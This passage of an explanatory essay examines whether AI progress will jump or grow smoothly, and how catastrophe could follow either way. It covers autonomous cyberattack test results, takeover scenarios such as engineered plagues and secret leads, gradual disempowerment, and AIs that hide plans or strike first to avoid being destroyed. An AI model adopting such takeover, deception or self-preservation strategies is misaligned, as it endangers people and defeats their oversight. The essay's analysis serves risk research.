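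Ord expects self-improvement to make the jumps between released models larger. Society would then have no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. In the example, there would never be a system at 20, 40 or 60 points.

### From no successes to nothing but successes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether AI can break into simulated company networks without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest network so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault. Shanklin's *OpenAI's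 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

Real companies would usually be harder to attack in some respects. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to the attack, and the network was small. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

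Graded tests of the same kind of skill show a smaller change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on tasks at four levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These are big gains, but GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly not starting from nothing. (It also did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so people's idea of difficulty is a poor guide to what AI finds difficult.)

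When a test is all-or-nothing, gradual improvement in ability can produce an almost sudden jump in results. Suppose an attack has 32 stages, as AISI's earlier simulation did, and the attacker must succeed at every one. If the stages are independent and the chance of success at each is p, the chance of finishing is p³².

| Success at each stage | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
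| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real attackers can retry a failed stage, so the numbers are only illustrative. But something similar happened on the earlier network, which was small and weakly defended. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 stages, about a third more than the 16 completed by the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

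The step is real, because the owner of a network cares whether the attacker gets to the end, and an attacker who fails at stage 31 may do far less damage than one who finishes. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, argues that straight lines on graphs "don't preclude huge jumps in practical impact". Still, a test that counts completed stages can give a warning that a test of full success cannot.

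Models can also keep improving after they reach a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra score equally well on AISI's hardest network, but Zorz reports that the median cost of a run fell from $429 to $168 between the two models, and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

### Seven months early

People disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was a jump at all. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding flaws in software from exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

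Sceptics had pointed out that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about the same. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so the gap became visible only when harder tests came out.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

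The trend would have put this level of skill in about November 2026, but it arrived seven months earlier, in April. That is a small jump compared with those in AI Impacts' study, which counts only jumps of ten years or more. Even so, anyone who had used the trend to plan new defences for the autumn would have been late.

### When the missing ability arrives

Uneven progress can cause jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, no faster than the best ocean liners a few years later, and it couldn't go far. Over the next sixteen years, aeroplanes steadily gained speed and range, but they couldn't fly across the ocean until 1919. The record speed for the crossing then jumped about fourfold, because aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before they could fly far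 enough to set it.

Long-range missiles made a similar jump in speed in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to go extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one that could do it was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace thinks people who had watched rockets improve could have predicted this.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a dangerous project needs five abilities, and AI already has four of them. Until AI gains the fifth, people are fairly safe, however fast the other four improve. Once it does, it can suddenly do the whole project, perhaps with the other four abilities already far above human level. This is why it helps to track the weakest necessary ability, not just the average. AI's uneven record across research tasks at OpenAI suggests that such gaps are common.

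Ord adds that some gaps in AI's abilities might last a long time. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, so even unlimited computing power might leave AI weak at work that nobody knows how to score. This weakness would be reassuring only if causing a catastrophe required that kind of work.

Overall indexes are bad at showing jumps in single abilities. If an index averages twenty abilities, and one goes from 0 to 100 while the rest stay the same, the index rises by 5 points. Grace found far more jumps in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures, with 4.6 per trend compared to 0.7.

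### Forecasting from part of a curve

As Ord points out, without strong assumptions we cannot tell from measurements so far whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because they cover only the levels of ability that AI has already passed. Fast growth can slow down later, and slow growth can speed up.

The three curves below all start at 1 and reach 5 after eight years. The first follows dA/dt = 0.1A² throughout. The second follows the same equation until it reaches 5, then rises by a constant 2.5 a year. The third rises by a constant 0.5 a year until it reaches 5, then follows dA/dt = 0.02A².

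| Year | Accelerates throughout | Accelerates, then linear | Linear, then accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | infinite | 10 | 6.3 |
| 18 | – | 30 | infinite |

In year eight, even someone with perfect measurements could not tell the first two apart, although one reaches infinity two years later and the other never does. Someone watching the third would see eight years of linear growth and might rule out an explosion that is ten years away.

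If AI becomes dangerous at 20, the first curve reaches that level after 9.5 years, the second after 14 and the third after 15.5. The second curve gets there before the third, even though the second has become linear and the third is heading for a singularity. So a forecast could be right about whether growth will be singular and still be wrong about which curve becomes dangerous first.

Ord still sees some use in measurements. If a 1% rise in ability has been raising the rate of progress by more than 1%, that is some evidence for an explosion, and a smaller increase is some evidence against one. He also suggests looking at how this figure has been changing, and at how far and how quickly the time for each round of self-improvement could fall.

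Extending a trend is much safer over months than over decades, because a forecast for the next few months depends only on the levels just ahead, but even short-term forecasts can be wrong. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks AI could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since beaten earlier projections. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

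Extending a trend can also overestimate future growth. Grace writes that the size of British warships followed something like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Its size was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. Ship size did not keep following the hyperbola, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

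### How often technologies jump

Sceptics have a good historical argument against expecting a huge jump in AI. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found only ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its past progress. That is about one large, clear jump per trend every thousand years, and such jumps made up 14% of all progress. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower.

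Nuclear weapons are the most worrying of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, tries to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It classifies 12 as having had a big jump at some point, and gives a rough guess that about 4 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. For technologies that do jump, it estimates the chance at about 1% a year. For AI, it raises the chance of ever seeing a large, clear jump from about 10% to 30%, but acknowledges that it has no principled method for this. It also notes that these rates might apply only while humans do the research.

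Progress in AI has been fairly smooth. AI Impacts found no sudden jump of ten or more years' worth of progress in computer chess between 1984 and 2018. It found none in image recognition either, even in 2012, when a program called AlexNet won the main contest by a margin that many people regard as a breakthrough.

However, AI moves so fast that almost nothing could put it ten years ahead of its trend. One commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a secret $1 trillion project at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Even that project would have been slightly less than four years ahead, too little to count in AI Impacts' study. The historical record is therefore good evidence against a century of unexpected progress arriving next year, but much weaker evidence against a jump of one or two years, which could be more than enough to defeat people's preparations.

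Another commenter thought the question of smoothness was nearly useless, since with enough hindsight and enough variables anyone can make a development look continuous. The commenter argued that we should ask instead whether it looked sudden to the people who had to respond, and gave the example of European ships, which improved gradually but appeared suddenly to the Aztecs. The post's author replied that the survey hadn't stretched the data to make developments look continuous, and that some of its jumps, such as wartime radar, did take the other side by surprise.

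### What a plateau is good for

If AI progress stalls, people get the same chance to catch up as they would in a deliberate pause. This is an advantage of irregular progress over steady progress at the same average speed, but it depends on people continuing to prepare during the stall. That is hard to justify to anyone who thinks AI has reached its limit.

Experts have mistaken a plateau for a limit before. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). Grace recounts that in 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of material that worked at around 30 kelvin. A related material worked above 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

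Progress may stay fast after such a breakthrough. Grace saw a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them a jump coincided with at least one such change. She warns that this quick observation needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon rather than another plateau.

A stall in software progress could also make the next burst bigger. If chips kept piling up during the stall, a new method could run on all of them at once. The *Takeoff* chapter of CeSIA's textbook calls this an overhang. The counterargument is that chipmakers would produce fewer chips if AI companies stopped buying them.

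Even if the best models stopped improving, other developers would catch up, and more people would gain access to similar abilities. In 2025, AISI found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in its security tests. Later tests showed a smaller gap, though AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, defenders may have only a few months between the first model that can carry out an attack and the first that anyone can download.

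## When growth without an explosion could end in catastrophe

If criminals got a powerful hacking tool a few months before defenders were ready, they could do enormous damage, but humanity would very probably recover. The claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe is much stronger. AI getting ahead of people's ability to track it is only one part of how such a catastrophe might happen, and the other parts need their own arguments.

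### From lost tracking to permanent loss

For AI itself to cause an existential catastrophe, roughly four things would have to be true:

1. Some AI system, or group of systems, becomes able to overpower people or to run society without them.
2. It pursues aims that conflict with people's survival or control.
3. People don't notice in time, or they notice and fail to stop it.
4. The loss is permanent.

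Even slow growth could make AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it continues long enough. For example, an AI that is 80 points below a dangerous level of capability and gains 2 points a year would reach that level in 40 years. The AI's aims depend mainly on how developers train it, although slower growth would give them more time to learn how to train it well. The growth rate matters most for whether people notice the danger and respond.

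Whether a catastrophe is permanent depends on what survives it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step in a chain of events leading to catastrophe is not evidence for the rest, and that extinction is especially hard to establish because people live in so many places and circumstances. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people. Disempowerment could be permanent without killing anyone, but only if people lost every realistic way of regaining control.

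The hostile aims could also come from a person. One LessWrong commenter, turchin, thought that even a fairly simple program could kill everybody if it helped someone design new viruses. The program would not need to improve itself, though killing people everywhere would still be difficult.

An intelligence explosion is therefore one of several ways to meet the ability condition. In the usual argument, as AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets it out, superhuman AI might gain its destructive powers through an explosion or simply by being extremely good at designing technology and at strategy.

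### If power comes before self-improvement

AI might become able to take over before it becomes a good AI researcher. According to *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (AlexMennen, 2017), AI can start an intelligence explosion once it is sufficiently better than people at designing AI, and it has a decisive strategic advantage once it is sufficiently better than humanity at achieving its goals. Either could happen first, because tasks vary a great deal in how hard they are for AI compared with people.

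Suppose AI is 40 points short of the skill needed to start an intelligence explosion and 20 points short of the skill needed to take over. If both skills grow linearly, by 5 points a year, AI could take over after four years but could not start an explosion until year eight.

An AI might also decide against improving itself. If it could not make a more capable successor share its aims, building one would be dangerous for it, much as building AI may be dangerous for people. AlexMennen thinks this is unlikely for an AI with an explicit description of what it wants, but most AI systems have no such description.

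In 2017 AI could hardly help with AI research, so it was natural to wonder whether such research would be unusually hard for machines. Companies have since made automating it a goal, and OpenAI's agents now finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they are given. AI has also become very good at breaking into computer networks, but taking over the world would require resources and a way to keep them as well. It now seems more likely that AI will pass the research threshold before it becomes able to take over the world. Still, AlexMennen argued only that the opposite order is plausible, which it remains.

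The same post concedes that AI would be less dangerous without an explosion, for several reasons. AI would exceed people by a smaller margin, so an attempt to take over would be more likely to fail. Keeping it inside a restricted computer system would be more useful, whereas AlexMennen considers containment pretty much hopeless after an explosion. People would find the danger easier to predict and could leave more of the safety work until later. They could also monitor the AI as it developed, and a less capable AI would be worse at exploiting any difference between the goals they meant to give it and the ones they gave it.

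These are serious concessions, and most of them seem right. The one about prediction is the weakest, since a modest gain in skill can take AI from always failing a long task to nearly always completing it. Another commenter, dogiv, added that the AI would have to beat people who were using narrower AI to help them plan. To do that, it would need to be considerably superhuman, which would take a lot of time and resources without an explosion.

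### An edge in one skill

Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, asks which skills an AI would need to gain a decisive advantage, and how good it would have to be at each. A hard takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly superhuman in a short time, would be enough because the AI would be better at everything. But a small edge might also be enough if it were in the right skill and if attacking were easier than defending.

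In the main example, an AI becomes better at biological attack than people are at biological defence, and is moderately good at logistics and production. It devastates human society with plagues, then uses drone factories it bought legally to build up its own infrastructure. This scenario hardly depends on how soon self-improvement runs into diminishing returns or how far intelligence can rise above the human level.

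Sotala cites the security writer Bruce Schneier's argument that attackers have an advantage because they adopt new technology faster than institutions do and only one of their attacks has to succeed. But Schneier also observes that society has mostly won so far, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it. Defenders will also have AI, and if progress is slow they will have more time to use it.

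The AI would also have to keep itself running after defeating humanity. If it ran on electricity from human-operated power stations, killing the operators would cut off its own power, so it would need the ability to rebuild as well as to destroy. This is probably the strongest objection to the scenario for now, because the robots and automated factories that could keep an AI running without people mostly don't exist.

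Slow growth would weaken that protection year by year. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on the post, noted that as people automate more of their infrastructure, an AI will find it easier to do without them and will also have more machinery to attack. If companies automated another 2% of the economy's essential work each year, the process would be linear and take fifty years. Nobody could say in which year it became dangerous, but an AI that needed people to survive in year five might no longer need them by year forty-five.

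Sotala adds that the ability an AI needs depends on what it wants. An AI that cares only about calculating digits of pi could use the most destructive methods available. One that cares about the happiness of people alive today would have to take over without killing many of them, which is harder. An AI that expects people to destroy it may attack before it is sure it can rebuild, because waiting would be worse for it. Such an attack could be a catastrophe for everyone else even if it didn't give the AI lasting control.

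### How long a lead would have to be

Slower growth should also make it harder for one AI project to overpower the rest of the world, but Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might still get far enough ahead to do so. He accepts Paul Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo guesses that if countries had Elo ratings for war, Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, which means an expected score of 91% against it. If a thirty-year lead was enough to conquer the world, three years should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and about four months when it is 100 times faster.

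A project could get such a lead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined, because it can use all the discoveries that others publish plus the ones it keeps secret. Suppose nine rivals each make 10 discoveries a year and publish half, while the leader makes 12. The table compares what happens if the leader also publishes half with what happens if it publishes nothing.

| | Leader publishes half | Leader publishes nothing |
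|---|---|---|
| Discoveries the leader can use, per year | 57 | 57 |
| Discoveries each rival can use, per year | 56 | 50 |
| Extra catching-up time rivals need, per year | about 1 week | about 7 weeks |
| Time to build a four-month lead | about 19 years | about 2.4 years |
| Time to build a three-year lead | 168 years | 21 years |

The leader makes only about 12% of all discoveries, and everyone's stock of discoveries grows linearly. The lead depends far more on secrecy than on the leader's slightly faster research. How long the secrecy must last depends heavily on the pace of progress. If progress is 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a secretive leader could be far enough ahead in less than three years, but if it is only 10 times faster, the leader would have to maintain secrecy for two decades.

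It would be hard to keep secrets for that long, and even harder to go without selling anything. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb despite having spies in the Manhattan Project, and that investors have supported AI companies through years of losses. But rivals that sold their technology could spend the proceeds on more chips and researchers, and in a fast-growing economy they might soon outspend the secretive project. A company could reduce this problem by selling access to its models without revealing how it made them, as the leading companies do now. A government could reduce it further by funding a secret project with taxes.

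Rivals could also form a coalition. Kokotajlo thinks this would be difficult because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition might itself become the dominant project.

The post put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in the future Christiano describes at 30% or more. That figure no longer deserves much weight, because Kokotajlo later added a note that the original argument "made a big mistake". The historical comparison also concerns whole countries, with armies and factories that a company with better software would lack. Present leads are short too. AISI found downloadable models only months behind the best ones, at a time when technology in general was moving nowhere near 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

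The idea of measuring a lead by how much progress fits into it survives these objections, and it applies to linear growth too.

### Losing influence by small steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a route that, unlike the previous ones, doesn't include something like an attack. They call it gradual disempowerment. They argue that even incremental improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and government until people can't recover it.

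Companies now need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that made its members unable to work or stay alive would not last long. If AI does the work instead, those needs disappear, and with them much of the reason for institutions to serve ordinary people. Losing influence in one area could also make people lose it faster in another. For example, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and AI-written media might persuade voters to accept this.

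*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* quotes and rejects Toby Ord's older view that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. The paper describes an accumulative scenario in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up. People usually discuss these harms as ethical or social problems.

Neither account requires exponential growth. If the share of society's important decisions made by people fell from 100% by 2 percentage points a year, people would make half of them after 25 years and none after 50, though no single year's change would look like a takeover.

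But people can hand over decisions without losing control of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A tax office that uses AI for everything could still be under human control if its staff could switch to another system and keep collecting taxes. It would be in a much worse position if nobody remembered how to do the work and the government could not survive a month without revenue.

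Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's estimates of the returns to software research, gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that wages would disappear but argues that people would still own the machines. If AI did 99% of the work and people owned 95% of the capital, most income would still go to people. They could pay truthful AI to invest for them and could tax any AI that earned money. People with money would also decide which films, news and ideas to fund.

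Davidson accepts that a few people might end up owning almost everything, but he doubts that everyone, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, would lose power if AI did what they wanted. Those leaders would be few enough to coordinate, and their AI advisers could tell them what was coming. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

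Defenders of the theory reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments can't. People can also lose control of what they formally own. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. However, the way English kings lost their power looks more like an ordinary struggle than a gradual drift that nobody noticed. Parliament's side executed one king after a civil war, and a later revolution drove out another.

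A better reply is that leaders might see the danger and hand over control anyway. A company that insists on human approval for every decision could lose to one that doesn't, and a leader might accept a century of wealth in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Davidson himself describes a scenario like this, in which about twenty leading AI companies compete across several countries and people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. Those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though he still ranks the danger below that of AI that actively seeks power.

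The competition could begin before AI can replace anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI. It also describes a more personal kind of disempowerment, in which relying on an assistant leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with judgements that are not really their own. Many people might experience this without humanity losing control of anything. It would matter more to gradual disempowerment if it affected the people responsible for noticing the problem.

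In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume the wrong kind of feedback. In the two he examines, each loss makes the next more likely, and hardly anyone fights back. But real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes reverse course. He compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

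The American votes against data centres support Jedlička, because people objected before AI had done serious damage to their towns. Such resistance makes it less likely that humans will lose power smoothly, but the outcome may still be unsafe. Jedlička thinks some of the worst disruption may come from how people react when they expect advanced AI to arrive, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. A country that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance might start a war to prevent it, even if AI progress was about to slow down.

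### More than one chance

The best general objection to all these routes is that slower progress gives people time to adapt. Collier makes this objection in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and that humanity gets only one try at making such a system safe. Collier answers that people will get several tries if progress is continuous, even if it is fast.

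Collier points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a "village idiot" and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. In that time, people have studied it and fixed some of its faults. For example, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for a jealous outburst at a journalist, but such openly hostile behaviour later became very rare. Collier agrees that the same fixes might not work on far more capable systems, but she expects enough continuity for today's research to be useful.

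The AI safety researcher Max Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The AI in the book's main story can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost power. Harms agrees that going slowly helps, but compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid. Earlier space missions would make success more likely, but people would still have only one chance.

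So the disagreement is partly about what counts as a try. People can fail many times and learn from it when the AI is too weak to take over, but not when it is strong enough. How useful the early failures are depends on whether their lessons carry over to stronger AI, and Harms gives a reason they might not. An AI that has no hope of taking over has no reason to plan for it, so the first AI that could succeed might also be the first to attempt it.

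In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording about an explosion. She still thinks the book's story needs a radical break between one system and the next, because its AI more or less wakes up overnight with a new ability and a new desire. That seems a fair criticism of the story, but it is less convincing against the general argument. An AI's ability could rise steadily past the point at which a takeover would work, and its best strategy would change at that point.

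Extra time also means more years of exposure to risk, which the objection tends to leave out. If powerful AI brings a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, the total risk is 63% over a century. If people learn enough to halve the yearly risk every ten years, the total never goes above about 15%, however long AI exists. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how slow growth makes people safer if they use the time to reduce the risk. Otherwise, it mostly spreads the same danger over more years.

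They would probably use at least some of it. Companies have already delayed models over safety problems, and Davidson expects that AI, unless badly misaligned, could do years of alignment research while gradual disempowerment was still under way. He thinks partial misalignment may be unstable because fairly well-aligned AI would help people finish aligning it. His argument is weaker if AI improves quickly at work people can check but slowly at work they can't, because alignment includes a lot of work that people can't check.

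### One AI or many

Slower growth would probably leave the world with many powerful AI systems instead of one. Yosarian2, another commenter on AlexMennen's post, pointed out that if AI levelled off around human ability, companies would sell copies of it all over the world for different purposes. AlexMennen called the omission an important oversight and added the point.

Having many AI systems removes some dangers, because no single mistake in training would decide everything and people could set some systems to watch others. But several systems could each have a decisive advantage over people without having one over each other. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, expects that AI could come to outnumber people, outperform them in many fields, and run inside military and economic systems. Whether people stayed in control would then depend on what those systems did as a group.

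*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers thousands of superhuman AIs that wait to change strategy until the change would succeed. They would have to trust each other, keep the plan from people and agree on how to divide what they gained, which would be hard for systems with different aims. Coordinating would be much easier if most of them were copies of a few models, because what users see as thousands of separate assistants might then have only three or four sets of aims.

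Competing AI systems might also harm people without coordinating. They could fight a war over resources people need, or bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford them. Laws that protect human property could prevent this, as they protect retired people now. But those laws would have to stay in force after the people they protect had stopped being useful to anyone with power.

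One actor could also dominate by controlling superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this as a separate danger from takeover by AI. It suggests spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping access to leading models open to many parties. Both measures would be easier under slow growth, because a leader would take longer to get far ahead.

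### What faster growth still changes

Faster growth makes most of these outcomes more likely, though none of them requires it. It turns a lead of a few months into a large difference in power, so one project or country is more likely to dominate. It leaves less time to notice a problem, argue about it and act. It also rules out some solutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some, such as an agreement to share power, have to come before an explosion, because whoever is winning afterwards has little reason to sign. If progress were slow, nobody would be sure of winning for many years, and countries could keep negotiating.

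Slower growth would probably also change the kind of catastrophe. A takeover by one system, or by the few people who control it, is most plausible when growth is fast. Slower growth makes conflict among many actors or a gradual loss of human influence relatively more likely. It also gives robots longer to spread before anything goes wrong, which makes it easier for an AI to meet Sotala's requirement that it be able to survive without people.

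The table assigns invented probabilities to the four conditions to show how much pace could matter. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able enough | 90% | 80% |
| Its aims conflict with people's | 50% | 40% |
| People fail to respond in time | 80% | 30% |
| The loss is permanent | 80% | 60% |
| All four | 29% | 6% |

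In this example, the chance of permanent catastrophe is 6% under slow growth, about a fifth of the chance under fast growth. Most of the difference comes from people responding better when growth is slow. If they responded no better than under fast growth, the total in the right-hand column would be 15%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions against using the same multiplication for every kind of AI risk. This one fits gradual disempowerment badly, because people may notice each step and accept it.
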